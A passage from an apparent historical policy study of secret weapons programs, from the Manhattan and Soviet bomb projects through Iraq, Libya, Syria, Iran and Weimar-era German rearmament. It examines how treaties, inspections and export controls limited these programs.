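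Compartmentalization caused more serious problems in the technical work. Enriched uranium can start a chain reaction by accident if workers put too much of it in one place, especially in water. Staff at Oak Ridge were storing it dangerously because they did not know how little could start a reaction, a figure that was also a secret of the bomb's design. Physicists from Los Alamos discovered the danger on a visit, and the Army then had to let them explain it.

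The project's leaders were also slow to make good use of a simple enrichment method that the Navy was developing. The method, thermal diffusion, could not easily produce bomb material on its own, but it could slightly enrich the uranium that went into Y-12. In the spring of 1944 Oppenheimer pointed this out to Groves, who ordered a plant within weeks. Brookings puts the plant's cost at under $16 million, compared with $478 million for Y-12. Groves later regretted that nobody had thought of combining the methods sooner. Secrecy was only partly to blame for the delay, since he and his advisers already knew of the Navy's work.

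Nobody has a reliable figure for the total delay caused by compartmentalization. Leo Szilard, a physicist who had helped persuade Roosevelt to begin atomic research, claimed after the war that it had delayed the project by more than a year. Groves maintained that it had made people more efficient by keeping them to their own jobs. Both men had an interest in the answer, and Szilard had fought with Groves for years.

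The arrangements at Los Alamos suggest that Szilard was at least right that compartmentalization hindered the work. Oppenheimer insisted that scientists there be free to discuss the whole problem with each other, and Groves accepted this despite his rule. As a result, Fuchs and Hall could learn much more than their own jobs required.

### The Soviet program under Beria

The Soviet Union began a small atomic project during the war, under the physicist Igor Kurchatov, but made it a national priority only after Hiroshima. On August 20, 1945, two weeks after the bombing, Stalin created a Special Committee to run the project and put Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, in charge.

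Beria's committee could largely set its own priority for materials, whereas Groves's officers had had to negotiate with the War Production Board for each increase in theirs. One member of the committee, Nikolai Voznesensky, ran the state planning agency and so divided up the country's materials. A new agency under Boris Vannikov, who had managed munitions production during the war, supervised the mines, factories and laboratories. The founding decree barred other organizations from interfering in this agency's work or asking about it without permission.

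In January 1946 Stalin told Kurchatov not to look for cheap solutions and to work on a large scale. He promised the scientists whatever help they needed, while much of the western Soviet Union was still in ruins.

Beria could also supply prisoners. Tens of thousands of them built the program's plants and towns, and others mined uranium. This was a brutal solution to the turnover that had troubled the Americans, because prisoners could not resign. But once their sentences ended, they could reveal what they had seen, so the authorities sent some who had worked at the weapons laboratory to remote parts of the country, where they could tell few people.

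Wellerstein has seen an estimate that about 600,000 people worked on the Soviet bomb, though he gives no source. An American intelligence estimate from 1950 was lower, at 330,000 to 460,000 people, most of them in mining. Either figure would make the effort roughly as large as the American one.

The most important Soviet sites were in closed cities, which did not appear on public maps and could not be entered or left without a permit. The weapons laboratory took over the town of Sarov, about 400 kilometers east of Moscow, and the town's name disappeared from official documents. The first plutonium plant was in the Urals, near Kyshtym.

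The Soviet program's greatest shortage was uranium. The United States and Britain had bought most of the high-grade ore they could find, chiefly from the Belgian Congo. They were seriously trying to deny the Soviet Union a key input, although no treaty required it. The remaining low-grade ore was good enough for reactors but made enriching uranium for a bomb slow and expensive, which is one reason the first Soviet weapon used plutonium.

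In 1945 a Soviet team in occupied Germany found more than 100 tons of uranium oxide. The Soviet Union then took ore from mines in Czechoslovakia and eastern Germany while it opened its own in Central Asia. It overcame its uranium shortage by mining very large quantities of low-grade ore, and it had little need to hide what it was mining.

| Step | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Large program begins | Summer 1942 | August 1945 |
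| First reactor works | December 2, 1942 | December 25, 1946 |
| First large plutonium reactor starts | September 1944 | June 1948 |
| First bomb test | July 16, 1945 | August 29, 1949 |

Both programs took a little over two and a half years to get from a first working reactor to a test. The Soviet program took about a year longer overall, and the extra year came before its first reactor, when it was short of uranium and pure graphite. The comparison is rough, because both countries had done some work earlier and the Soviet Union knew from the start that a bomb was possible.

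Soviet scientists also had the plutonium bomb design from Fuchs and Hall, and they copied it for their first test. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the program one to two years. By that estimate, the Soviet Union would have had a bomb by about 1951 without spies.

### The forecasts and the filter papers

American predictions of when the Soviet Union would first test a bomb varied widely. In 1944 Bush and the chemist James Conant thought another advanced country could catch up in three or four years. Groves expected the Soviet Union to need as long as 20 years. He knew how much high-grade ore the West controlled, and he doubted that Soviet industry could build the plants.

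In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) estimated that the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb in mid-1950 at the earliest and most probably in mid-1953. The Soviets tested one the next month in Kazakhstan. On September 20, more than three weeks after the test, the agency circulated the same dates again.

By then another part of the government already had the evidence. The Air Force had begun flying planes with filter papers that collected airborne dust. On September 3 a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up unusual radioactivity. Other flights collected more, and laboratories found fresh fission products that matched an atomic explosion. Truman, by now president, announced the discovery on September 23. The Soviet news agency responded that there had been large blasting works for construction and that the country had possessed the secret of the bomb since 1947.

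The United States could detect the explosion from outside Soviet territory because the wind carried debris there. It had been much less able to detect the reactor, the mines and the closed cities. American officials had a fair idea that a program existed, but without access to the sites they could not tell how far along it was, and they got the date wrong.

### The ban that nobody adopted

The United States tried to create an international ban while the Soviet program was under way. In March 1946 a committee led by Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, published a plan. It was prepared mainly by consultants, including Oppenheimer, under David Lilienthal, the head of the Tennessee Valley Authority.

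The Acheson-Lilienthal report rejected relying on a promise not to make bombs, checked by inspectors. If governments could run their own enrichment plants and reactors, it argued, inspectors would have to prove what each one was really for, and states would always suspect each other of cheating. It proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. Any such plant under national control would then be a violation, whatever its purpose. The NPT later let states operate these plants themselves.

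Bernard Baruch, a financier Truman had chosen to present the American proposal, took a revised version to the United Nations on June 14, 1946. He had added punishments for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape them. The United States would give up its own bombs only after the system was working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones, and then discuss controls, the reverse of Baruch's order. He also refused to give up the veto. Soviet leaders believed Baruch's plan would open their mines and factories to foreigners while the Americans still had the only bombs. The Americans thought the Soviet plan required them to disarm in return for a promise that nobody could check.

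At the end of December the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not take effect without Soviet agreement, and the talks went on without result until 1948. Kurchatov had started his first reactor in Moscow days before the vote.

If the Soviet Union had accepted the plan and kept that reactor secret, its program would have become a hidden violation. Foreign staff would have had a right to look for the reactor. The international authority would have owned the uranium mines, making the low-grade ore that Soviet miners dug in large quantities much harder to use. Because the Soviet Union joined no such agreement, it could continue building.

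### Peacetime work under the threat of attack

By the time Stalin created the Special Committee, Japan had announced its surrender. The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the war, and a famine in 1946 and 1947 killed perhaps a million more. The government still found labor, metal and power for the atomic program, partly because wartime controls had never fully ended and the state already owned the factories. An elected government in peacetime would have had more trouble, and the American program declined after 1945 as workers left and Congress argued over who should run it.

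One could object that the Soviet program had to fear discovery as much as a program that breaks a treaty. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs until 1949, and some Americans argued for attacking the Soviet Union before it built its own. Soviet leaders took the danger seriously enough to place the main plants deep inland, keep foreigners far away and strengthen their air defenses.

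The objection is right about the motive for secrecy, but fear of attack did not keep the Soviet program small. A smaller reactor would have been easier to hide but would have taken longer to make enough plutonium for a bomb. Stalin chose the large plant because the American monopoly made him want a bomb as soon as possible.

He could take that risk because an attack on the Soviet Union would have meant a major war. The United States had fewer than a dozen bombs in mid-1946, and the Soviet army could have advanced into Western Europe in response. This kind of strength puts the Soviet Union among Narang's sprinters. The United States also had no agreed procedure for demanding entry to a suspect site, and no treaty violation to rally other countries around.

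Fear of bombing did eventually affect how the Soviet Union built its plants. In early 1950 the government decided to put a new plutonium plant inside a mountain in Siberia, where it would be much harder to destroy. The first reactor there could start only after years of tunneling, but the Soviet Union had already tested a bomb and could wait for the next plant.

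## Programs hidden from inspectors and suppliers: Iraq, Libya, Syria and Iran

In June 1981 Iraq lost a reactor to bombing, an attack of the kind the Soviet Union had only feared. Iraq then spent ten years on a program it meant to hide from both Israel and the IAEA.

Before the raid, Iraq had tried to get plutonium from plants it could buy openly. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, writes that Iraq first asked France for a type of reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight bombs a year. France refused and agreed in 1975 to sell a research reactor that made plutonium much less efficiently. In 1979 Iraqi scientists estimated that they could get about 2 kilograms a year from it, a quarter of what the IAEA thought a bomb required. French estimates were about twice as high, and Israeli estimates were four times as high.

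Even 2 kilograms would have been hard to take unnoticed. Reiter agrees with Gruemm that outsiders would probably have noticed, and thinks France would then have stopped supplying fuel. French technicians were at the site every day, and producing enough plutonium for a bomb would have required about 1,200 movements of highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool. If Reiter is right, inspectors and the supplier had largely blocked this route to a bomb before Israel attacked.

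Historians disagree about how serious the weapons effort was at that point. Reiter cites an Iraqi scientist's claim that Saddam Hussein ordered his staff to build a bomb in December 1979. But the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, using several new Iraqi sources, finds in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the raid triggered a covert weapons program that had not existed before, and also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. A USC Dornsife article quotes her description of the earlier effort as "both directionless and disorganized".

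### The decision to stay in the treaty

In September 1981 Saddam brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, the country's leading nuclear physicist, whom he had held in prison since 1979 on suspicion of helping the opposition. Jafar soon ran the enrichment program. He also persuaded Saddam to stay in the NPT, arguing that Iraq's enemies would treat a withdrawal as proof of Iraq's intentions. "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them," he said, according to Reiter.

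Staying in the treaty helped Iraq. Inspectors could confirm that the French reactor was in ruins, which reassured other governments. Leaving would also have alarmed suppliers and given Israel a better reason to attack again. But as long as Iraq stayed, it had to leave the whole weapons program out of its reports to the agency and hide it from the firms and governments that would have refused to help had they known. This need for secrecy first affected Iraq's choice of technique.

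### An old method from Oak Ridge

In the second half of 1981 Iraqi scientists compared the known ways of enriching uranium and chose the electromagnetic method, which the United States had used at Y-12. Albright, an American physicist who took part in the later inspections and had access to Iraqi documents, gives their reasons in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (1997). The United States had declassified much of the method after the Second World War, Iraqi workshops could build the prototypes, and the main equipment was not on international export-control lists. The scientists thought centrifuges, which are far more efficient, were too difficult for Iraq at the time.

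The ban explains only part of this choice. Iraq's engineers had never built an enrichment plant, so large machines with few moving parts suited them, and they might have preferred such machines even if every supplier had been willing to sell. But without a ban, Iraq could have used its oil money to try to hire a foreign company to design something better.

The scientists knew the method would be expensive and labor-intensive and would take long development before it produced anything. It proved slower than they hoped. Iraq formally began the program in late 1981 but did not sign a contract for its first production plant, at Tarmiya north of Baghdad, until 1987. The Manhattan Project took about half that time to go from approval to a tested bomb.

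Electromagnetic enrichment was also harder to hide than centrifuge enrichment, because the plants are big and release much more uranium into their surroundings. The National Academies consider it highly unlikely that a state enriching uranium in secret would use such a technology unless it could not get centrifuges. Iraq was more or less in that position in 1981. Controls on sensitive exports had pushed it toward a plant that outsiders were more likely to notice, but for several years no inspector went to look.

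Iraq also pursued a second route for a while. France declined to rebuild the bombed reactor, so in 1985 Iraq began designing a secret one of its own. Reiter reports that the designers planned to take pumps, heat exchangers and generators from the wreck, presumably because new ones would have been hard to buy. Iraq essentially gave up the project in 1988, after it lost the competition for resources to the electromagnetic program. The IAEA later found that the project had never gone beyond theoretical studies.

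### Sites, purchases and people

In late 1987 Iraq decided to build a copy of the Tarmiya plant at Ash Sharqat, about 200 kilometers northwest of Baghdad. Only Iraqis worked on it. Planners originally meant both plants to start at about the same time, but later decided to delay the copy until Tarmiya was fully running. So Iraq was paying for a second set of buildings before it had machines that worked well enough to fill the first.

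Fear of another air raid probably explains the duplicate plant better than fear of inspectors does. A second plant is useful if the first is bombed, but it also gives inspectors another chance to discover the program. After 1981 Iraq also dispersed and disguised its facilities, with advice from the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service. Published accounts of Iraq's spending do not separate the cost of hiding from inspectors from the cost of protecting against air raids.

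Iraq was fairly successful at buying equipment abroad. A Yugoslav firm did construction work at Tarmiya, other goods came from West Germany and Japan, and uranium ore came from Brazil, Portugal and Niger. Iraq's general intelligence service, the Mukhabarat, took part in the secret buying. Iraq first denied this, but when inspectors produced copies of its own papers, its representative said the service had handled only a very small part of the purchases (United Nations, 1997).

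The purchase Iraq failed to make may have mattered most. An electromagnetic plant produces much more from slightly enriched uranium than from natural uranium, which is why Groves added the thermal diffusion plant at Oak Ridge. Each of the two Iraqi plants was designed to make 15 kilograms of bomb material a year from natural uranium. Iraqi estimates of the output from slightly enriched uranium ranged from roughly 40 to 50 kilograms.

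A lawful seller would have delivered such uranium under safeguards, so in the late 1980s Iraq looked for a supply outside them, especially from Brazil. The inspectors concluded that this search had failed. Iraq also tried to make its own. One method went badly and lost most of its support in 1987 or 1988, and another was approaching the pilot stage in 1991. By Iraq's own estimates, the lack of such uranium would have cut each plant's possible output by about two-thirds, assuming the machines worked.

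The program was large despite all this. Reiter writes that it grew after the raid from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. The staff figure fits the CIA's 1993 testimony to Congress that Iraq probably still had more than 7,000 nuclear scientists and technicians. The spending is less certain. Albright puts enrichment alone at more than $1 billion, and Reiter does not break down his much larger total.

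Iraq was shorter of experienced people than of money. A state that has promised not to build a bomb cannot advertise for engineers who know how to make bomb material, so most of Iraq's staff had to learn on the job. The main exception was the centrifuge team, which got help from German experts from 1988. It reached them through businessmen who were already supplying Iraq with conventional weapons and missile technology. Albright calls this help the key to the team's steady progress. By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge and the equipment to make more.

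### How far Iraq had come by 1991

Iraq says it formally decided to build weapons in 1988 and planned to have the first by the summer of 1991. Accounts in Albright and Reiter show how far each part of the effort was from its goal when the American-led coalition began bombing in January 1991.

| Effort | Goal | Position by the start of the Gulf War |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic plant at Tarmiya | 15 kg of bomb material a year | At least a year behind schedule; first 15 kg in 1992 at the earliest, and in 1993 or later without slightly enriched uranium |
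| Copy at Ash Sharqat | The same | Buildings almost complete; machines expected in the mid-1990s |
| Centrifuge plant | 1,000 machines making 10 kg a year | A few years from operation |
| Secret reactor | Plutonium | Given up in 1988 at the design stage |
| Rushed bomb from inspected reactor fuel | One bomb within six months of August 1990 | Several months late |

Inspectors found no sign that Iraq had built a weapon or made more than a few grams of usable material. FAS's *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a compilation of IAEA reports to the Security Council, mentions about five grams of plutonium from laboratory work at Tuwaitha. By the IAEA's measure, a bomb needs more than a thousand times that amount.

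In 1990, two weeks after invading Kuwait, Iraq's leaders ordered a breakout attempt, a rushed effort to build a bomb. The work had been under way for four months when the British minister reassured Parliament that December. Albright judges that Iraq was unlikely to finish a device before the summer or the end of 1991, and a missile warhead would have taken significantly longer because the existing design was too big.

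Braut-Hegghammer describes Iraq as standing on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability by this time. That is fair if one crude bomb counts as a capability, but a steady supply was further off. Reiter cites Albright's estimate that Iraq would have had enough enriched uranium for two bombs by 1995 and for three more each year from 1997.

### What inspectors missed and what they may look for now

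Inspectors in the 1980s checked declared material at declared sites, and only the reactor fuel in the table was declared. Iraq continued to conceal parts of its program after its defeat, when the Security Council ordered it to reveal everything. FAS reports that Iraq's first declaration, in April 1991, listed 23 buildings at Tuwaitha and a plant that processed uranium ore. It left out both electromagnetic plants, the centrifuge sites and the places where Iraq was developing the weapon itself.

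The inspectors now had the right to go anywhere, so Iraq tried to hide equipment from them. It stripped the equipment from Tuwaitha and Tarmiya, buried it, dug it up again and moved it between sites in convoys. At one military camp, guards stopped inspectors at the front gate, but the inspectors photographed trucks leaving by the back. Iraqi personnel fired warning shots. That autumn another team obtained a large store of documents, some of which proved that a site Iraq had called a materials center was for developing and making nuclear weapons.

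Even so, inspectors took years to learn the rest. The Security Council had set deadlines in days, and Baute recalls that the IAEA's special team for Iraq began with three professionals. Much of the centrifuge story came out only in August 1995, when Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, who had supervised the program, defected to Jordan. Iraq expected him to talk, so it handed over more than 500,000 pages of hidden documents. Iraq had thus hidden an important part of its program for four years from inspectors with almost unlimited rights, even though it had lost a war and was under sanctions.

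No ordinary member of the NPT would accept inspections like those, so the reforms of the 1990s were milder. In 1992 the agency's board asked states to report a new nuclear plant as soon as they decided to build it. Under the old rule, they could wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. States that accept the Additional Protocol of 1997 must also describe activities that involve no nuclear material, and inspectors can ask to enter places the state never listed. The National Academies explain that inspectors normally give at least 24 hours' notice and state their reasons. Once inside, they may examine shipping records, measure radiation and take environmental samples.

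The samples are probably the most useful addition. Enriching uranium or extracting plutonium scatters microscopic particles, which inspectors can collect by wiping a wall or a tank. A laboratory can then tell whether someone has enriched uranium there, and how far. The National Academies think sampling is highly likely to reveal any significant enrichment at a site that inspectors have reason to visit. Sampling is much less useful for finding an unknown site, because a centrifuge plant releases so little material that air sampling cannot reliably detect it over large areas at a reasonable cost.

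Baute believes that with these powers Iraq could not have done most of its secret work in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha. He also thinks the agency would have known more if it had analyzed the many published reports about Iraq in the late 1980s. Both claims are plausible, but Tarmiya would have been harder to uncover, since inspectors would have needed a reason to ask about a supposed transformer factory. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, point out that the protocol applies only in states that consent to it and that each big improvement in detection has followed a crisis. A government planning to cheat can decline to sign, although refusing attracts attention.

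### Hiding or bad management

The ban seems to be a large part of the reason Iraq had no bomb by 1991, but Braut-Hegghammer's later work gives more weight to the way Saddam ran his country. CISAC's *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons*, which presents her comparison of Iraq and Libya, says that Saddam split the state into competing parts to keep power for himself. This left officials unable to supervise a complicated technical project. VCDNP, a disarmament research center in Vienna, adds in a summary of one of her talks that neither Saddam nor Muammar Gaddafi of Libya made the bomb his top priority.

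Iraq's enrichment program, which pursued at least five methods, gives this view plenty of support. In August 1987 the gaseous diffusion group, led by Mahdi Obeidi, broke away from Jafar and moved to a new site under Kamel, where it took up centrifuges. Inspectors mostly attributed the split to personal conflict and to the group's belief that Jafar's machines would fail. Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear official, said that Obeidi had boasted to Kamel that his equipment could enrich uranium, failed to demonstrate it when Kamel asked, and then blamed Jafar. Hamza is a doubtful witness, since Albright, who once wrote with him, later said he had exaggerated his experiences. But no account suggests that the two teams worked well together.

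The two explanations overlap, because secrecy protects bad managers. If only a handful of officials are allowed to know about a program, few people can challenge a false claim or ask why a plant is late. Few members of Congress could question the Manhattan Project either, but its leaders could bring in DuPont and other companies that had built large plants before. Iraq had few such companies at home and could not tell foreign ones what it wanted.

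The recorded reason for each delay would be the best evidence for telling the explanations apart. Hiding caused the delay if Tarmiya's engineers spent months waiting for goods that no one would sell them, or moving work to avoid attention. A better-run state, even under the ban, would have avoided any delays from machines that broke down because of poor design or because rival teams would not share what they knew. Albright mainly describes technical problems with the separators at Tarmiya, which suggests a lack of skill, though outside help might have solved those problems sooner.

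Iraq's missile projects would be a useful comparison, because the ministry that took over the nuclear program in 1988 also developed missiles, which no treaty forbade at the time. If the missile projects ran as late as the enrichment plants did, the ban on nuclear weapons could hardly be the main cause of the delays. Iraq told inspectors that a large missile meant to carry the bomb would not have been ready until 1993. But one project is not enough to show whether the ministry's missile work generally ran as late, particularly without that project's original schedule.

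The centrifuge program sped up once foreign experts arrived, but the team got those experts through its new patron, Kamel. Because better supplies and a change of management came at nearly the same time, nobody can tell from this episode alone which one helped more.

On present evidence, the ban better explains why Iraq used an outdated method and could not get the uranium that would have made it productive, while weak management and inexperience better explain why the first plant was late even by Iraq's own schedule, which already allowed for secrecy. Braut-Hegghammer's article is consistent with this, since it mentions both the harder route that the raid forced on Iraq and the "gross inefficiencies" that followed.

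### Libya and the ship with the centrifuge parts

Libya also joined the NPT and then worked toward a bomb in secret, but it could make much less itself than Iraq could. CISAC reports that Gaddafi went further than Saddam and dismantled state institutions in pursuit of what he called a "stateless state". Libya therefore tried to buy an enrichment plant in pieces from a smuggling network run by A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer who had earlier bought equipment abroad for his own country's program.

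American and British intelligence had been watching the network. In October 2003 they tracked a shipment of centrifuge parts on the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship bound for Libya. The owner diverted the ship to an Italian port, where officials removed the parts. In December Libya announced that it would give up its program, and disclosed the details early the next year. The National Academies note that Libya had received substantial help but had not yet produced any bomb material.

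The seizure was only one reason Gaddafi gave up. Libya had already begun secret talks with Britain and the United States in March 2003, as the invasion of Iraq was starting, and it wanted relief from sanctions. But the seizure showed how exposed the program was. Libya depended on a single network that foreign intelligence services had penetrated. Iraq could design replacements for what it failed to buy, even if they were worse and took years, but Libya had too few engineers to do that.

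### Syria and the single reactor

Syria built a reactor in the desert near the Euphrates with North Korean help and did not report it to the IAEA. The reactor was inside a plain building with few outward signs of security. Israeli aircraft destroyed it on September 6, 2007. Syria denied it had been a reactor, cleared the ruins and put up another building. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the destroyed building had very likely been a reactor that Syria was required to declare.

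Syria had kept its reactor secret for several years. In 2005 the National Academies called it practically impossible to hide a plutonium reactor, largely because a running reactor gives off heat that satellites can detect. Syria's reactor had not yet started, so it gave off no heat. Narang told MIT that no one had expected Bashar al-Assad, Syria's president, to hide a reactor above ground, and that Assad "came within weeks of the finish line".

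That describes the reactor better than the bomb. Syria would still have had to run the reactor for a long time and then extract the plutonium, and investigators never publicly identified a plant for extracting it. A single raid set the program back to the beginning. One small site is harder for outsiders to notice than a network of plants, but the state loses everything if they notice it. Narang thinks rulers like Assad often accept this risk because they expect that, if caught, they will lose the program but keep power. Assad stayed in power until rebels overthrew him in 2024 for other reasons.

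### Iran after exposure

Iran had more scientists and industry than Libya or Syria, and outsiders found its plants before they could produce much. In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed a secret nuclear site at Natanz. That December the press published satellite photographs of two Iranian sites, and the Washington Institute observed that only a visit could establish what the sites were for. In 2003 inspectors went to Natanz and found a centrifuge plant under construction. Because no uranium had arrived, Iran could argue that the old 180-day rule had not yet required it to report the plant. But the inspectors also learned of earlier experiments with nuclear material that Iran plainly should have declared.

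In September 2009 the leaders of the United States, Britain and France revealed a second enrichment plant, at Fordow, which Iran was building inside a mountain near Qom. Iran had told the IAEA about it only days before, apparently after learning that the plant had been discovered. Iran had accepted the stricter reporting rule in 2003 but announced in 2007 that it would stop following it. The IAEA replied that a state could not drop the rule on its own.

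Exposure hurt Iran mainly through sanctions. The Security Council began imposing them in 2006 and tightened them in 2010. In 2012 the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil and the United States penalized foreign banks that helped pay for it, which cut Iran's oil exports roughly in half. These measures damaged the whole economy, and the damage far exceeded the cost of the program itself. They also helped bring about the 2015 agreement, under which Iran limited enrichment and allowed closer inspection in return for sanctions relief. Shaw credits that agreement with delaying Iran's progress and strengthening Iranian opposition to building a bomb.

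After the United States left the agreement in 2018, Iran gradually exceeded its limits, mostly in the open. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which needed little further enrichment to become bomb material. The IAEA knew roughly how much there was because it was still inspecting the plants that made it. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on June 13, and the United States struck Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan on June 22.

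Iran had no bomb almost 23 years after the exposure of Natanz, but exposure did not cause all of that delay. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had stopped work on the weapon itself in 2003, and Narang classifies Iran as having deliberately waited for long periods. Outside pressure was probably one reason for that choice.

The attacks of June 2025 badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants and left outsiders knowing much less about its uranium. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July, and the Security Council's old sanctions came back into force in September. In November 2025 the agency reported that it had been unable to verify Iran's stock of enriched uranium since the bombing.

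## Cases that fit neither type

Iraq, Libya, Syria and Iran each simultaneously faced a legal ban, inspectors, export controls and the threat of sanctions or attack. It is therefore impossible to tell from their histories which of these kept a program small. Five other states ran secret programs that faced only some of these constraints. The table compares those programs on the five questions that distinguish secret state programs from programs hidden from a treaty. Germany has three rows because its position changed twice.

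| Program | Does an agreement forbid it? | Does an outside body have a right to inspect? | Do outsiders control key inputs? | What follows discovery? | Can the state mobilize? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1920 to January 1927 | Yes | Yes, anywhere in the country | Few | Forced destruction of weapons, longer foreign occupation | Hardly |
| Germany, 1927 to March 1935 | Yes | Only if the League of Nations Council voted for an investigation | Few | Protests; sanctions possible | Hardly at first, largely by 1934 |
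| Germany, from March 1935 | Yes, but Hitler repudiated it | On paper only | Few | Protests | Yes |
| Soviet biological weapons, after 1972 | Yes | No | Few | Diplomatic protest | Yes, under civilian cover |
| Pakistan, 1970s and 1980s | No | Only at some civil sites | Yes | Loss of aid and supplies, perhaps an air strike | Yes, within a poor economy |
| South Africa, 1974 to 1990 | No | Not at its main enrichment plant | Some | More sanctions and isolation | Yes, but it planned a small force |
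| Israel, 1958 to 1969 | No | No, but Americans visited by arrangement | Yes, but they sold | Loss of American support | Yes, within a small economy |

### Germany under the Versailles Treaty

The 1919 Treaty of Versailles limited Germany's army to 100,000 men and its navy to 15,000, and banned it from having an air force, tanks, submarines or poison gas. Allied commissions oversaw the destruction of its surplus weapons. Under the treaty text, in the Office of the Historian's *Section IV.—Inter-Allied Commissions of Control (Art. 203 to 210)*, they could go anywhere in Germany as often as they wished, at Germany's expense. IAEA inspectors had no comparable right in Iraq before 1991. According to Time's *Momentous Transition*, about 200 Allied officers spent seven years touring garrisons, forts, ships and factories.

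The commission's officers met a lot of obstruction. The Auckland Star's *Arms in Germany* (1925) reported the commission's complaint that the Germans were secretly keeping surplus weapons and hiding the military training of young men. But the officers achieved most of what they had come to do. *Disarmament in Perspective* (Burns and Urquidi, 1968), a study for the American arms control agency, reports that the officers had inspected nearly 7,000 factories by 1924. They found about twice as many arms sites as the German authorities had reported. By 1923 they had destroyed more equipment than Germany had owned at the start of the First World War.

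Most of what the army hid was small. In February 1927, about a month after the inspectors left, General Wilhelm Heye told the German cabinet that the army controlled illegal stocks of about 350,000 rifles, 12,000 machine guns and 675 artillery pieces. He estimated that the ammunition would last for one day of battle. The army had no tanks, gas weapons or pilots.

Some of the work that was hard to hide in Germany went abroad. The aircraft maker Junkers set up a plant in Russia. In 1922 the arms manufacturer Krupp created a front company in Rotterdam where its naval designers could keep working on submarines, and shipyards in Spain and Finland later built prototypes. A German-funded gas factory in Russia closed in 1925 after the Russians complained that the Germans were telling them too little.

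The land commission, the last of the three main commissions, withdrew on January 31, 1927, though a UK Parliament record mentions that certain Allied experts stayed on. The treaty still obliged Germany to assist any investigation that the Council of the League of Nations voted for, but nobody now had a standing right to go wherever they liked. If the inspectors had been the only thing holding Germany back, rearmament should have sped up once they were gone. The historian Berenice Carroll looked for such a change in the army's mobilization plans and supply studies, and Burns and Urquidi report that she found no significant one.

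In 1931 the army had ten tanks and 70 aircraft. Its war plan called for 21 divisions, or about 300,000 men, but its supply office thought this unrealistic because there were too few weapons. A British attaché saw troops with anti-tank guns that had real carriages and sights but wooden barrels. He assumed the army could make proper barrels in secret and fit them within hours.

Carroll identifies several restraints that remained after the inspectors left. The limits were part of German law, and many Germans approved of disarmament. Governments did not want to ruin their foreign policy by cheating too openly, foreign attachés and spies might still find a violation, and the League of Nations could impose sanctions. The big chemical firms, including I.G. Farben, refused to help the army develop gas weapons, apparently because they feared for their business abroad. After 1929, the Depression also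 left less money for weapons.

Another possibility is that the inspectors' work continued to limit the German army after they left. They had destroyed gun lathes, shell presses and test sites, and an army of 100,000 could train few staff officers. In late 1933 Adolf Hitler, chancellor since January, ordered the army to triple to 300,000 men. The army took about 18 months to reach that size, largely because it was short of arms and equipment.

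The figures below show how the program grew in each period. Historians differ on the size of the army under Hitler, so the table gives a range.

| Period | Army | Aircraft | Military share of national output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under inspection, 1920 to January 1927 | Limit of 100,000; inspectors estimated at least 180,000 in 1925 | Inspectors had destroyed the air force by spring 1922 | Small |
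| No inspectors, 1927 to 1932 | 96,000 to 100,000, plus about 7,000 men trained illegally in 1929 | 70 in the army's hands in 1931 | Small |
| Hidden rearmament under Hitler, 1933 to March 1935 | 102,000 to 130,000 in April 1933; 240,000 to 290,000 in late 1934 | 368 built in 1933; 1,968 in 1934 | 1 percent in 1933 |
| Open rearmament, from March 1935 | Target of 550,000 | 3,183 built in 1935; 5,112 in 1936 | 10 percent in 1935; 20 percent by 1938 |

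The spending shares come from the economic historian Adam Tooze, as reported in *Hitler's American dream*, a Times Higher Education review of his book. He writes that no capitalist state had ever shifted so much of its production to the military in peacetime. The aircraft production figures come from the HyperWar Foundation's *Development of German Air Power, 1933–34*, an appendix to a British official history.

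Aircraft production grew fastest while the ban was in force and Germany still denied having an air force. Factories built no combat aircraft in 1933 and 840 in 1934. Total output rose more than fivefold in 1934 and by about 60 percent in 1935. When Hitler announced the air force in March 1935, it already had more than 1,800 aircraft and 20,000 personnel, according to the RAF Museum's *The Rise of the Luftwaffe*.

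Openness made more difference to the army than to aircraft production. An aircraft factory could pass as a civilian business, since Germany was allowed to make civil aircraft. But conscription needed a public law, and families and the foreign press would notice if hundreds of thousands of young men were called up. Hitler introduced conscription on March 16, 1935, along with the target of 550,000 men.

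By then German rearmament was barely secret. In October 1933 the French general staff believed that the German army had about 140,000 men, close to the middle of later estimates for that autumn. France had already sent London a dossier on German violations that August, hoping for British support before the League. The British foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, avoided answering it for months because he feared that a complaint would wreck the disarmament talks in Geneva. In December he objected that Britain's information came from secret sources and could not serve as proof. In January 1934 the Foreign Office warned that a French appeal to the League would bring the two countries into direct conflict, and France apparently dropped the matter.

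Simon's objection suited a government that did not want to act, but Burns and Urquidi think the gap it described was real. Spies and attachés could tell the British and French governments what Germany was doing, but no standing agency could officially and publicly confirm it, as the inspectors who left in 1927 could have done. The League Council could have voted for an investigation, but Britain did not want the matter brought before the Council.

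Hitler still feared punishment at first. The League of Nations governed the Saar, a coal-mining region on the French border, whose people would vote in January 1935 on whether to rejoin Germany. German leaders worried that a flagrant violation before the vote might lead France to occupy the region. Germany got the Saar back on March 1, and Hitler announced the air force eight days later. After that he preferred to exaggerate German strength.

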